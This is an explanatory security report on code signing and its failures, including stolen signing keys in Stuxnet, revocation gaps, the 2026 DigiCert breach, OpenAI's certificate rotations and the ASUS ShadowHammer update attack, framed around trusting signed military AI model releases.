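# Stolen signing keys and compromised build pipelines: what past signed malware implies for trusting military model releases

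## What does a digital signature on software prove?

Code signing attaches a digital signature to a program or update so that the computer receiving it can check who released the file and whether anyone has changed it since. The publisher computes the signature from the file with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Much of everyday computing depends on this check. Windows will not normally install a driver, a privileged program that controls hardware, unless it has a trusted signature, and many update programs install a new version automatically if the right publisher signed it.

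Attackers have distributed malicious code with valid signatures many times. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, included a driver with a valid signature in the name of the Taiwanese chipmaker Realtek. Tampered updates from ASUS and SolarWinds and a tampered client from the telephone-software firm 3CX all carried their makers' own signatures. MITRE ATT&CK's *Subvert Trust Controls* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, last revised in November 2026, lists dozens of such cases. In one of the newer ones, a group known as TeamPCP got into the release workflows of legitimate software projects, so that malicious packages came out with the projects' own signatures. Nobody had broken the cryptography in any of these cases.

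AI developers can also sign their models. A model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it behaves. A model release is a set of files approved for use, containing a version of the weights and the configuration and software needed to run it. A military computer that accepts a release because its signature is valid relies on the same kind of check that Stuxnet passed.

### From a file to a signature

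Signing begins with a hash, a short number that a computer derives from a file of any length. For a file containing only the word "hello", the common hash function SHA-256 gives a 64-digit hexadecimal number that begins 2cf24dba. If the h is capitalised, the number begins 185f8db3 and has no visible relation to the first. The publisher signs only the hash, so a sound hash function must also make it infeasible to find two files with the same hash. The makers of Flame, another piece of espionage malware, defeated an older function called MD5 and passed their file off as a Windows update. *Certified Malware*, a 2017 study of signed Windows malware by Kim, Kwon and Dumitras, describes the attack. Such attacks have been largely impractical since Microsoft stopped accepting MD5 certificates in 2013.

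The publisher then applies its private key, the signing key, to the hash. A toy version of RSA, a widely used signature scheme, is small enough to follow by hand. Let the file be three bytes, 12, 20 and 6, and let its "hash" be the remainder when their sum is divided by 33. The sum is 38, so the hash is 5. The publisher's private key is the exponent 7 and its public key is the exponent 3. To sign, the publisher computes

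5⁷ mod 33 = 14

and ships the number 14 with the file. The user's computer hashes the file and gets 5. It also applies the public key to the signature, 14³ mod 33, and gets 5 again. The two agree and the check passes.

Suppose that someone changes the last byte from 6 to 7 while the file is on its way. The file now hashes to 6, the signature still yields 5, and the check fails. To repair it the attacker would need 6⁷ mod 33, which is 30, and computing that takes the private key. (With numbers this small anyone could work the key out. Real RSA keys for publicly trusted code signing have at least 3,072 bits.)

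Suppose the same byte is instead changed an hour earlier, on the publisher's own build machine. The publisher hashes the altered file, gets 6, signs it and ships the file with the signature 30. The user's computer works out 30³ mod 33 and gets 6, so the check passes, because the signature was made from the altered file. WeLiveSecurity, the blog of the security company ESET, drew the same distinction in 2010 when explaining Stuxnet: a virus that infects a file after signing breaks the signature, while a file infected before signing is working malware with a valid signature.

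### Names, dates and revocation

A public key is a number, so the user's computer needs a way to link it to a particular company. A certificate provides that link. It is a statement, signed by a certificate authority such as DigiCert or Sectigo, that a public key belongs to a named organisation. Another authority may have certified that authority's key, and the chain ends at a root key that the operating system's maker installed in advance. An industry body, the CA/Browser Forum, sets the rules for these certificates. Its *Latest Code Signing Baseline Requirements* (2026) cap a certificate's life at 460 days. Since June 2023 the rules have also required publishers to keep their private keys in tamper-resistant hardware. Under these rules, a certificate identifies a publisher, not a particular piece of software.

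Certificates expire, but people run programs for years. Publishers therefore often send the signature to a timestamp authority, an independent service that adds the date and signs the result. A computer can then accept an old program whose certificate has expired, because the certificate was valid on the day of signing.

Timestamps make it hard to choose a date for revocation, a certificate authority's notice that a certificate should no longer be trusted from a stated date. Suppose an authority issues a certificate in January, a thief copies the key in March, and the authority finds out in June. If it revokes the certificate from June, everything the thief signed and timestamped before then stays valid. Revoking from January invalidates the malware's signatures, but also those on every legitimate program the publisher signed in those months. The right date is when the key was stolen in March,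 but often nobody knows it. In *The Broken Shield*, a 2018 follow-up, Kim, Kwon and colleagues found signed malware that remained valid after revocation because the authority had set the wrong date.

More often there is no revocation at all. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, gathered 11,797 certificates that trusted authorities had issued and that someone had used to sign Windows malware. The authorities had revoked 2,072 of them, or 17.6%, and 91,346 of the malware samples still passed Microsoft's own checking tool. The picture on Apple's computers looks only somewhat better: *MALET & Katalina* (2026), a study of macOS malware, found that 28.4% of the samples with certificates from trusted authorities had had them revoked. (The first figure counts certificates and the second counts samples, so the two are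 only roughly comparable.)

### The path of an update

*Security Considerations for Code Signing* (Cooper, Regenscheid and colleagues, 2018), a white paper from the US standards institute NIST and the National Security Agency, distinguishes three roles in handling an update: the developer, the signer and the verifier.

Developers change the source code, and colleagues review the change. The build pipeline, the machines and steps that produce the released files, then fetches the reviewed source and its dependencies, which are libraries that other people wrote and the program needs. It compiles everything into files that a computer can run. After testing, a developer submits those files for signing. The signer confirms that this person may request a signature and preferably asks a second person to approve. The signer then uses a hardware module that holds the key to sign the files' hash. A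 timestamp authority dates the signature, and the publisher puts the result on a download server.

The update program downloads the file to the user's machine. Before the update is installed, the verifier recomputes the file's hash and checks it against the signature. It follows the chain of certificates to a root it already holds, and checks the dates, the certificate's permitted use and, where it can, the revocation status. A well-designed verifier also rejects any version older than the installed one, because an attacker could otherwise send out an old release with a known vulnerability and a valid signature.

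The publisher signs the file late in this sequence. Once it is signed, a hostile network or a hijacked download server cannot alter it unnoticed. The user must still trust the publisher about the earlier review, build and dependencies.

### What a valid signature establishes

A valid signature proves that someone able to use the signing key signed these bytes. Cooper and colleagues go further and say it identifies "who was in control of the code at the time it was signed", which is true as long as only the publisher can use the key. The CA/Browser Forum includes this assumption in its definition of a signature, which a signatory must create by means it can keep "under its sole control". Once a key is stolen, "you don't know who really signed the file", as WeLiveSecurity put it, because the certificate still names the publisher even when the thief did the signing.

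Even when the right publisher signed the files, the user cannot tell from the signature whether they match the source code that people reviewed. The hash depends only on the finished files, not on how they were built.

The check also does not show that the code is safe. A certificate authority verifies the applicant's identity but does not examine the program, and operating system makers do not vet ordinary applications either. A reputable company can sign a program that has a serious flaw. The signer may also not be the product's maker. Rogue Authority's *Reading a RAT’s Orders* (2026), an analysis carried out and written up by an AI model, describes a remote-control trojan posing as the media player Light Alloy. Its valid signature was in the name of an Estonian company with no apparent connection to the player, and the certificate was five days old when someone used it to sign the file.

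### Routes to a valid signature on malicious code

The most direct way to sign malware in a publisher's name is to steal the publisher's signing key. A thief who copies the key from the publisher's machines can then sign any file on any computer, as Stuxnet's makers are thought to have done. Zhao and colleagues attributed 238 of the malware-signing certificates they studied to stolen keys or to intruders on the signing machine. That is surely an undercount, because they relied largely on the reasons certificate authorities give for revoking certificates, which are seldom published. Malware of this kind first appeared on VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus engines, an average of 66 days after signing, compared with 25 days for malware signed under a stolen identity.

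An attacker can also obtain a certificate fraudulently, without stealing the publisher's key. In January 2001 the certificate authority VeriSign issued two certificates in the name of "Microsoft Corporation" to someone who falsely claimed to work there. Other attackers have set up shell companies to get certificates. Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026) describes a group that created more than a thousand certificates through Microsoft's own signing service and charged other criminals thousands of dollars to sign their malware. Microsoft revoked the certificates, and thinks the group "very likely" used stolen American and Canadian identities to pass the identity checks. Each certificate could sign new files for only 72 hours, but a timestamped signature stays valid after its certificate expires.

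Sometimes attackers compromise the certificate authority itself. In April 2026, attackers used a customer chat to send DigiCert's support staff a malicious file disguised as a screenshot. According to SecurityWeek, the malware infected two machines, and DigiCert found one the next day and the other only on April 14. The attackers used this access to reach an internal support portal and obtain "extended validation" certificates, which require the strictest identity checks. DigiCert revoked 60 certificates, according to Hackread's *Hackers Trick DigiCert Into Issuing Certificates Used to Sign Malware*, but the attackers had already signed malware called Zhong Stealer.

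An attacker or dishonest employee can misuse the signing process without copying a key or faking an identity, by getting a malicious file into the queue for the publisher's own system to sign. The hardware that the rules now require makes a key hard to copy, but it offers little protection against someone who can send it a file to sign. TeamPCP's intrusions into release workflows are a recent example.

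An attacker can also alter the build before the software is signed. The malicious code enters as the pipeline turns source code into a program, so reviewers find nothing wrong in the source. The SolarWinds attackers worked this way. An earlier example is W32/Induc.A, which researchers found in 2009. It looked on developers' machines for files that the compiler for the Delphi programming language needed, and planted its code in them. The developers then compiled the malware into their own products and could sign and ship it without knowing. Kim and colleagues studied a malware family that spread through developers' machines this way, and estimated that it could reach 93,016 other computers from 180 of those machines.

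An attacker can compromise a program without breaking into any of the publisher's machines by altering a dependency. Most programs contain libraries from other projects, and if an attacker changes one of those, the publisher will compile it and sign the result. A signature on the library does not protect against this if the attacker altered the library before its own project signed it.

### Faults in the program that checks

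Signature checks can fail even when the signing is sound. Kim and colleagues copied signatures from legitimate files onto known malware. The signatures did not match the malware, so a correct check would have rejected them, but a copied signature could be enough to make 34 antivirus products stop detecting it. Nearly a third of the signed malware in the study carried such mismatched signatures. MITRE ATT&CK reports that a group called MirrorFace used a subtler method, exploiting a known weakness in Microsoft's verification to append encrypted data to a signature without making it look invalid.

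Attackers can also change the parts of a file that its signature does not cover. Unmitigated Risk's *How Microsoft Code Signing Became Part of a Trust Subversion Toolchain* describes attackers who embedded their own settings in ScreenConnect, a legitimate remote-support program. The program then connected to the attackers' server, and ConnectWise's signature on it remained valid.

Revoking a certificate is a poor remedy for faults like these, because no key has been stolen and revocation would disable the publisher's legitimate software along with the malware. If the check itself is wrong, the developer of the checking program has to fix it, and every user has to install the fix. When Kim and colleagues told the antivirus companies about the copied signatures, two confirmed the problem, and one of those planned a fix.

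## What happens when a signing key is stolen?

Stuxnet was a worm designed to sabotage industrial machinery. Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011), by Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, describes how the worm searched for the Windows computers that engineers use to program Siemens industrial controllers, changed the controllers' code and hid the changes. About 60% of the infected computers that Symantec counted were in Iran.

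The worm used a driver called mrxcls.sys to start again each time an infected computer restarted. Windows loaded the driver early in startup, as Chappell explains in *The MRXCLS.SYS Malware Loader*. The driver then watched for three programs and inserted the worm into them as they opened. One runs on every Windows machine, while the other two are likely to be found only on the worm's real targets.

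### The drivers and their signatures

The driver was a year old before anyone signed it. Kaspersky's researchers worked out the dates in Securelist's *Stuxnet/Duqu*, after a related spying program, Duqu, was discovered in 2011.

| Driver | Compiled | Signature | Where it turned up |
|---|---|---|---|
| mrxcls.sys | 1 January 2009 | None | Stuxnet, June 2009 |
| mrxcls.sys | 1 January 2009 | Realtek, 25 January 2010 | Stuxnet, March and April 2010 |
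| mrxnet.sys | 25 January 2010 | Realtek, 25 January 2010 | Stuxnet, March and April 2010 |
| rtniczw.sys | 1 January 2009 | Realtek, 18 March 2010 | A computer with Duqu on it, 2011 |
| jmidebs.sys | 14 July 2010 | JMicron, date unknown | In circulation, July 2010 |

Stuxnet's makers added mrxnet.sys in 2010 to hide the worm's files on USB drives, and signed both drivers on the day they compiled it.

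The driver rtniczw.sys is the same as the 2009 driver except that its settings have different names. Kaspersky thinks the makers kept a master copy and edited it for each new job. Any edit to a signed driver invalidates its signature, so each edited copy had to be signed again. The signature on rtniczw.sys is dated seven weeks after the first signing, so the makers could still use Realtek's key then. They had either copied the key or could still get access to a machine that held it.

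On 17 July 2010, a day after the certificate authority VeriSign revoked Realtek's certificate, ESET found jmidebs.sys, a driver signed in the name of JMicron, another Taiwanese chip company. Nobody has confirmed the widespread assumption that Stuxnet's makers were replacing the revoked certificate. Kaspersky had detected the driver only twice, once in Russia and once in Ukraine, according to Securelist's *Myrtus and Guava, Episode 4*, and it never found a version of the worm that installed it. Its researchers later concluded that neither jmidebs.sys nor rtniczw.sys had been part of Stuxnet. Some of the JMicron driver's code reappears in Duqu's drivers, and they believe that one team was behind both Stuxnet and Duqu, which would mean that the stolen keys served more than one operation.

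### What the signatures gained

The 32-bit versions of Windows did not require every driver to be signed, though Chappell says they did recorded when a signature was missing. The cryptographer Peter Gutmann explained in *A mighty fortress is our PKI, Part II* (2010) that a 32-bit machine would show a warning when someone installed an unsigned driver, while a 64-bit machine would not use the driver at all. With Realtek's signature, the driver raised no warning. Symantec's researchers thought its makers wanted to avoid suspicion. The signature may also have helped the driver get past antivirus software, which often skips signed files, as Kim and colleagues noted in *Certified Malware*.

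Stuxnet spread and gained administrator rights by exploiting four Windows flaws that Microsoft had not yet fixed. It needed those rights to install its signed driver, so the signature did not get the worm onto a computer.

It is hard to say how much the signatures helped Stuxnet spread. Symantec traced about 12,000 infections back to five organisations, and the March 2010 version, which had signed drivers, accounted for 69% of them. But that version was also the first to exploit a flaw in Windows shortcut files that let it run automatically from a USB drive, and Symantec had few samples of the 2009 version to compare. The April 2010 version was almost identical to March's, including the signatures, but caused fewer infections. The unsigned 2009 version had also circulated for about a year before anyone publicly reported Stuxnet, so the worm could go largely unnoticed without a signature.

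### How the thieves may have got the keys

Within days of the JMicron driver's discovery, Kaspersky suggested in Securelist's *Stuxnet and stolen certificates* that both companies had been infected with a Trojan such as Zeus, which stole keys and certificates along with passwords. The thieves could then have used the keys themselves or sold them. Gutmann's account makes this plausible. He wrote that many developers saw signing as a nuisance and left their keys unprotected, chose "password" as the password, or wrote the password into the script that built the software. Several families of malware could already steal keys. But nobody has published evidence of such an infection at Realtek or JMicron.

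Another theory is that an insider took the keys. Kaspersky thought this was possible because both companies seem to have had offices in the Hsinchu Science and Industrial Park in Taiwan. Symantec's researchers used the same fact to suggest, in a scenario they labelled as speculation, that someone may have entered both buildings and stolen the keys. The shared location is weak evidence for either theory, because many of Taiwan's chip companies are in that park.

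None of these theories is established. In 2011, after another year of work on the drivers, Kaspersky still described the origin of the certificates as unknown.

### Why revocation did not undo the harm

VeriSign revoked Realtek's certificate on 16 July 2010 and JMicron's on 22 July. The next day, Kaspersky wrote in Securelist's *Stuxnet signed certificates frequently asked questions* that Stuxnet could still infect computers and that its driver would "still load without any warning". Revocation only prevented the thieves from signing anything new. Realtek's and JMicron's genuine drivers would also keep working, and both companies had new certificates for future drivers.

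Kaspersky attributed this to the way certificates work. VeriSign may have set the revocation to take effect after January 2010, which would leave a driver timestamped that month valid. Or computers may never have checked the certificate's status, in which case they would have kept loading the driver whatever the revocation date. Gutmann called revocation checking in those years "hit-and-miss".

The revocation also came late. The last of the initial infections Symantec traced dates from 13 May 2010, and VirusBlokAda, a security company in Belarus, reported the worm on 17 June. VeriSign revoked the certificate a month later, having learned of the problem from the news, according to Gutmann. Symantec's researchers thought the attackers had probably finished their initial attack before anyone discovered them.

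Many of the computers that mattered most could not have received the notice anyway. A computer learns of a revocation by downloading the authority's list of revoked certificates or by asking its server about a particular one, and both normally require a connection. The machines that engineers used to program the controllers were mostly on no network at all. Military systems that operate disconnected have the same difficulty. (Stuxnet was better equipped here: its copies could update one another across a local network without reaching the internet.)

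A computer that cannot look up a certificate's status can reject the file or accept it. According to *The Broken Shield*, by Kim and colleagues, the industry's rules were to treat the file as unsigned. A permanently offline machine that followed those rules would also reject the signature on every genuine driver. A computer that accepts the file keeps working, but it continues to trust a certificate after the authority has revoked it.

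### Too widely used to revoke

Gutmann opposed the revocation. Realtek had signed vast numbers of drivers, and he expected far more damage than the worm had done if computers really did stop trusting them. JMicron made controllers for disk drives, and a computer that blocked its disk driver might not start. He wrote that certificates like these were "too widely-used to revoke", and that he would not have revoked them for drivers on 64-bit machines. He also doubted that revocation protected anyone, since antivirus companies had added the malware to their lists as soon as they knew of it.

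Kaspersky's figures for JMicron support part of his argument. Its list of known good software contained 124 programs signed with the certificate, while the company had detected the malicious driver twice. Revoking everything signed with the certificate would have affected far more legitimate programs than malicious ones.

But the malware found so far is a poor measure of what a thief with a working key can do. Until someone revokes the certificate, the thief can sign a new file every day, and antivirus companies have to find each one. Revoking it from a current date stops this without affecting older drivers, as Kaspersky described, but malware already in circulation is also unaffected.

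Backdating the revocation would block that malware too, but it would also block genuine programs the owner signed after the theft. Zhao and colleagues found that 77.8% of certificates with stolen keys were used to sign harmless software after the theft, presumably because the owners had not noticed it.

### Measurements of signed malware, 2017 to 2026

For years the evidence on signed malware consisted mostly of individual cases. *Certified Malware* was the first systematic study, and it was small. It examined more than 150,000 malware samples from a 2014 data set and found 325 with signatures, according to Threatpost's *Assessing Weaknesses in Public Key Infrastructure*. Of these, 189 had valid signatures, according to Security Affairs' *Malware signed with stolen Digital code-signing certificates continues to bypass security software*.

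In 2018 Kim and colleagues studied revocation using 145,582 code-signing certificates. No public register of these certificates exists, so they estimated the number of compromised ones with a method that biologists use to count fish. Suppose that one security company knows of 100 compromised certificates, another knows of 50, and 20 are on both lists. The first company has found 20 of the second's 50, or 40%. If it has found the same share of all compromised certificates, its 100 are 40% of a total of 250. Using this method, Kim and colleagues estimated that even a large antivirus company saw only about 36.5% of the compromised certificates. The true share may be lower, because security companies exchange samples. Their lists therefore overlap more than they would by chance, which makes the estimated total too small.

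In the same study, certificate authorities took an average of 171.4 days to revoke a certificate after malware signed with it had appeared, although the rules called for them to begin investigating within 24 hours and normally to revoke within seven days. In 62 cases the authority set the wrong revocation date, which left the signatures on 402 malware files valid. Another 788 certificates contained no address where a computer could check their status, so revoking them would not have warned users.

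The study by Zhao and colleagues, published in February 2026, is far larger. It covers 3,216,113 signed malicious files, of which 1,330,838 are malware in the strict sense and the rest are unwanted programs such as adware. Most of the malware had signatures that fail a proper check. The signatures on 228,206 files used certificates from trusted authorities, and Zhao and colleagues traced 7,010 of those files to a stolen key or an intruder on the signing machine. They could not tell how the attacker had obtained the signature for 95% of the 228,206, so the study cannot show how common key theft is.

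The new study offers little sign that revocation has improved. It found that 17.6% of abused certificates had been revoked, compared with 27 of 111 (24.3%) in the 2017 study, but the samples differ too much to call this a decline. Authorities still set the wrong revocation date about as often as before. They misdated 322 of the 1,354 revoked certificates that Zhao and colleagues could check, and the signatures on 2,792 malware files remained valid. *MALET & Katalina* suggests that certificates used to sign Mac malware could have been revoked earlier, because antivirus companies could already see the certificates' identifiers when they detected the malware.

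Zhao and colleagues also found certificates that nobody can revoke. An authority revokes a publisher's certificate through a signed list, and by default Windows requires the list to be signed with the same authority certificate that signed the publisher's. When the authority's certificate expires, a European standard requires the authority to destroy its key, so it can no longer revoke the publisher's certificate, yet signatures on timestamped malware remain valid. Of 9,725 abused certificates still unrevoked, 3,789 (39%) were in this position. Zhao and colleagues call them "ghost certificates". One from 2016 was used to sign more than 60 harmless programs before it was used to sign malware, including a sample linked to the hacking group APT27. The authority confirmed that it could not revoke the certificate. Windows blocks that sample, but other malware signed with the same certificate still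 passes.

### Keeping the key in hardware

The rules in force since 2023 would have required Realtek to keep its key in tamper-resistant hardware. A Trojan like Zeus could not then have copied the key and sent it to its operators.

An attacker who controls the signing computer can still use a hardware device that holds the key to sign files, but only while the access lasts. If Realtek's key had been in such a device, whoever signed rtniczw.sys in March 2010 would have needed to get in again or to have kept access since January. A record of what the device signed could also have shown which files to reject, and from what date. The device would not have stopped an insider with permission to sign, or a burglar who took it and knew its password, although the owner would probably have noticed that it was missing.

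Certificate authorities have also shortened the life of code signing certificates, which limits how long a thief can use a key. The maximum drops from 39 months to 459 days for certificates issued from February 2026, according to DigiCert's *Moving to 459-day validity for public Code Signing certificates* (2025).

### Microsoft withdraws trust from older drivers

For drivers, Microsoft has gone further and stopped relying on keys held by driver makers. Under a scheme from the early 2000s, outside certificate authorities issued driver makers certificates that Windows trusted, and the makers managed their own keys. Waxman (2026) says in *Advancing Windows driver security* that this "led to abuse and credential theft". Microsoft ended the scheme in 2021 and all its certificates have since expired, but Windows continued to trust many of the drivers signed under it.

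The April 2026 update to Windows 11 and Windows Server 2025 began to change that. By default, Windows will now load a driver only if Microsoft has signed it or it is on a list of reputable older drivers. Before signing, Microsoft checks the maker's identity, scans the driver for malware and requires test results. The maker no longer holds the key that Windows trusts, so a thief cannot steal it from the maker. Microsoft's own keys and checks now matter more, because nearly every new driver depends on them.

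Microsoft also had to deal with Gutmann's objection, since many people still depend on old drivers. It based its list of exceptions on two years of data about which drivers people's computers load. Each computer also starts in a trial mode that blocks nothing. According to Microsoft's *The Windows Driver Policy*, a computer leaves this mode after 100 hours of use and three restarts (two on a server) without loading a driver that the policy would block. Loading such a driver resets the count to zero.

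This should prevent most breakdowns, but a computer that regularly uses an unlisted old driver may stay in trial mode indefinitely. The same seems true of a computer where an attacker has already installed a malicious driver of this kind, because that driver also resets the count. The policy does not cover ordinary programs or versions of Windows older than those Microsoft lists.

### DigiCert, April 2026

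In April 2026, attackers deceived DigiCert's support staff and took the codes that customers use to collect new certificates, so they did not need to steal a publisher's key. DigiCert's incident report is Bug 2033170 on Mozilla's public tracker for certificate authorities. *DigiCert Misissuance via Support-Channel Compromise (Mozilla Bug 2033170)* (NewMaxx, 2026) summarizes it in detail.

DigiCert's defences blocked the malicious file four times on 2 April, but the fifth attempt infected a support analyst's computer. The company dealt with that infection and thought it had contained the incident. It had not checked whether every exposed employee's computer was running its security software. The attackers had also compromised a second analyst's computer, which was not running the software.

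Support analysts could view a customer's account as the customer would see it, including the initialization codes for certificates that DigiCert had approved but the customer had not yet collected. Anyone with such a code could collect the certificate, according to DigiCert's explanation in SecurityWeek's *DigiCert Revokes Certificates After Support Portal Hack*. The attackers therefore received real certificates in the names of companies that had passed DigiCert's strictest checks. Storing keys in hardware did not protect those companies, because the attackers did not need their existing keys.

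Outsiders were the first to notice the malware signed with DigiCert certificates. They began reporting it on 5 April, and the company at first handled the reports as routine complaints. It reopened the investigation nine days later and found the second computer. DigiCert called itself "lucky" that a researcher had kept in touch with its support team, according to Help Net Security's *DigiCert breached via malicious screensaver file*. DigiCert revoked 60 certificates and tied 27 of them to the attackers. Outsiders had reported 11 of those 27, and DigiCert found the other 16 itself. It revoked the remaining 33 because the attackers might have seen their codes.

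DigiCert revoked each certificate within 24 hours of identifying it, and dated the revocation back to the day of issue. Backdating invalidates everything signed with the certificate, including any undiscovered malware. DigiCert could do this with far less disruption than VeriSign could have in 2010. The attackers had collected the 27 certificates before the customers did, so probably little or no genuine software was signed with them. The company has since hidden the codes from support staff who view customer accounts, restricted the file types allowed in support chats, and required multi-factor authentication for administrative work.

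In *Microsoft Defender incorrectly flagged DigiCert root certificates as malware*, Hanspal (2026) says in a statement for DigiCert that the company "quickly revoked" the certificates. This is fair if measured from when DigiCert identified each one, but the first outside reports came up to twelve days before the last revocations.

Hanspal's statement was about a different problem, a Microsoft antivirus update that labelled some of DigiCert's root certificates as a Trojan. The antivirus program then removed them from some computers. Those roots support the certificates of many companies unconnected to the attack. Microsoft corrected the error and restored the certificates. SANS, a security training organisation, reported that Microsoft had linked the mistake to the breach, but Hanspal treats the two as separate events.

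### OpenAI's two rotations

OpenAI had to replace its signing certificates twice in the spring of 2026. On 31 March an attacker released a malicious version of Axios, a widely used software library, and one of OpenAI's automated workflows downloaded and ran it. The workflow helped sign the company's Mac applications, including ChatGPT, and had access to the signing certificate and key. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) attributes the incident to a configuration error. The workflow fetched whatever code a movable label pointed to instead of a fixed version, and it set no minimum age for new packages.

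OpenAI treated the certificate as compromised, even though it concluded that the malware had "likely not" sent the signing material out, because of when the malware ran and when the workflow loaded the certificate. The company also found no malware signed in its name and no unexpected use of the certificate. These are its own findings, though it hired an outside forensics firm.

Even so, OpenAI announced on 10 April that it would not revoke the certificate until 8 May. Revocation could stop people from installing its genuine applications or opening them for the first time, so it wanted to give users time to update. It could wait because macOS also blocks, by default, newly downloaded applications that Apple has not approved, or "notarized". OpenAI worked with Apple to stop new approvals under the old certificate. A thief with the key could still have signed a fake ChatGPT, but a user would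 have had to override a warning to run it. OpenAI said it would revoke the certificate sooner if it saw any misuse.

Five days after that deadline, the company announced another exposure. Malware from the attack on TanStack, another widely used library, had reached two employees' computers and taken a limited amount of what OpenAI calls "credential material" from its source code repositories. Those repositories also held signing certificates for its products. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) lists the signing keys for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android as affected but does not say whether any were stolen. OpenAI again found no malware signed in its name.

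The company replaced the certificates on all four systems and scheduled the revocation that would affect Mac users for 12 June, for the same reasons as before. After the Axios incident, it had begun to introduce a minimum age for new packages, among other controls, but the two employees' computers did not yet have the settings that would have prevented the download.

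## How did ASUS's update service deliver malware signed by ASUS?

In 2018, attackers signed malware with certificates belonging to the Taiwanese computer maker ASUS and sent it out from ASUS's own update servers. Stuxnet's makers had also used other companies' certificates, but they had to spread the worm themselves.

The attackers used ASUS Live Update, a program that ASUS preinstalled on most new computers to keep drivers, applications and firmware current. Between June and November 2018, Live Update downloaded a file called setup.exe that looked like a new version of the program. The file contained a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only under conditions chosen by whoever planted it. This backdoor activated only if the computer was one of several hundred the attackers had picked in advance. Kaspersky found the file on a customer's computer on 29 January 2019 and named the campaign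 Operation ShadowHammer.

### An old program with a new signature

The attackers started with a finished ASUS program from March 2015. According to Kaspersky's April 2019 technical report, *Operation ShadowHammer*, they overwrote part of it with their own code without changing the file's size. Kaspersky also found the original, which had a valid signature and no malware. The attackers signed the altered file again, and the new signature was also valid.

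The attackers signed the malicious files with two ASUS certificates. AhnLab's *Does Operation ShadowHammer Only Target ASUS Certificate?* independently confirmed both. The first certificate expired on 1 August 2018. None of the files had a timestamp, so signatures made with that certificate became invalid that day, and the attackers needed the second to continue. Kaspersky suggested that they left out the timestamps to hide when the operation took place.

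Nobody has established how the attackers got the files signed. Kaspersky wrote "We do not have definitive answers", but thought the attackers had most likely copied the signing material or misused a computer on ASUS's network that had it installed. The genuine ASUS programs it examined from the period used a different, "extended validation" certificate, which has stricter rules for the hardware that holds the key. Kaspersky believed the attackers could not reach that hardware.

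Vitaly Kamluk, who led the research, also thought the attackers could reach ASUS's signing server but not its build machines, because they used the same old program every time. That is plausible, but someone with a copied key and access to the update servers would have left the same evidence. Kaspersky's press release *Operation ShadowHammer* (2019), issued a few weeks before the technical report, referred to "stolen digital certificates", a stronger claim than the technical report supports.

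It is also unclear how the attackers first got into ASUS. Kaspersky considered an earlier attack on CCleaner, a popular clean-up program, as a possible route, because ASUS was among that attack's targets.

Kaspersky found related malware in signed programs from three other Asian companies, including game developers. Unlike in the ASUS case, the malicious code appeared to have been added while the programs were being built. Kaspersky found an altered linker, the tool that joins compiled pieces into a finished program. The altered version swapped in a malicious library when the program being built had a particular name. Kaspersky could not tell whether a developer had installed the altered linker or intruders had put it there.

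### How many computers, and which ones

Kaspersky detected the altered updater on the computers of more than 57,000 of its users. The Register (2019) reported that Symantec found it on at least 13,000 machines. Each company could count only its own customers, so the total must be higher, but the larger figures are estimates. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2019-007* (2019) estimated that around 500,000 computers were potentially affected, while Kaspersky's press release said the number might be more than a million. The later technical report said only that the exact total was unknown.

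The attackers were targeting very few of these machines. Every network adapter has a MAC address, an identifier that its manufacturer assigns. The altered updater hashed the MAC address of every adapter in the computer and compared the results with a built-in list. If it found a match, it contacted a website made to look like ASUS's and downloaded a second program. Otherwise, it wrote a small settings file containing dates a week ahead and contacted no server.

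The list held only hashes of the addresses, but Kaspersky recovered all of them, more than 600 from over 200 samples of the file. The addresses showed who had made the adapters, but not who owned the computers. The samples contained 14 different lists, ranging from eight to 307 entries.

The number of targets may not have been 600. Kaspersky may have missed some samples, and it pointed out that at least one address belonged to a virtual adapter and was the same for everyone who used that adapter. For a similar shared address, used by the virtual-machine software VMware, the attackers also required a match with the computer's real network card to avoid infecting the wrong machine.

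The second program's function is unknown. The attackers' website closed in November 2018, before anyone discovered the campaign, and neither Kaspersky nor AhnLab could obtain a copy of the program.

The computer scientist Steven Bellovin was convinced that an intelligence agency was responsible. In *A Dangerous, Norm-Destroying Attack* (2019), he argued that an ordinary thief would not have ignored almost all the infected computers, and that linking MAC addresses to particular targets takes good intelligence. Limiting the attack to a few machines also made discovery less likely. Kaspersky thought the campaign was "probably related" to a group called BARIUM but did not know who the intended victims were.

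### ASUS's response

Kaspersky told ASUS about the attack on 31 January 2019. A month later, ASUS was still signing new software with one of the compromised certificates. The public learned of the attack from the press on 25 March, and The Register reported that ASUS had not warned its customers.

The next day, ASUS (2019) said that it had been contacting affected users and that the attack had reached "a small number of devices". This is hard to reconcile with 57,000 detections by one antivirus company, unless ASUS was counting only the intended targets. ASUS also released version 3.6.8 of Live Update, with extra checks on updates and stronger encryption, and a tool for people to check their computers.

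In April ASUS introduced what it called a "tiered certificate structure", according to Tom's Hardware's *Asus Updates Security Following Operation ShadowHammer Attack*, and published new versions of its programs. It also assured users that all earlier ASUS software from official sources was safe, TechPowerUp (2019) reported, although the malware had also come from an official source.

Kaspersky wanted ASUS's compromised certificates revoked, but acknowledged that this would be difficult because ASUS had used them to sign at least 3,000 legitimate files. Revocation should have been easier than in Realtek's case because the malware's signatures had no timestamps. On a computer that checked for revocation, those signatures would have failed whatever revocation date the certificate authority chose, while legitimate files timestamped before that date could have stayed valid.

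More than six years later, in December 2025, ASUS added the attack to CVE, a public catalogue of security flaws. The entry, MITRE's *CVE-2025-59374* (2025), covers versions of Live Update before 3.6.6 and gives October 2021 as the end of support for the program. It describes the old compromise, not a new one. On the same day, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the entry to its list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. SecurityWeek reported that CISA urged federal agencies to stop using Live Update, and the vulnerability database GCVE (2026) lists 7 January 2026 as the deadline for action.

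### What a test would have shown

Many organisations try an update on a few machines before installing it everywhere. Suppose that a million computers received the altered updater and 600 of them were targets. A computer chosen at random is then a target with probability 0.0006, and the chance that a random sample of 1,000 contains no target is

(1 − 0.0006)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

The sample would therefore include at least one target only about 45% of the time. Raising that to 95% would take a sample of about 5,000 machines. With CERT-EU's lower estimate of 500,000 computers, a sample of 1,000 would include a target about 70% of the time.

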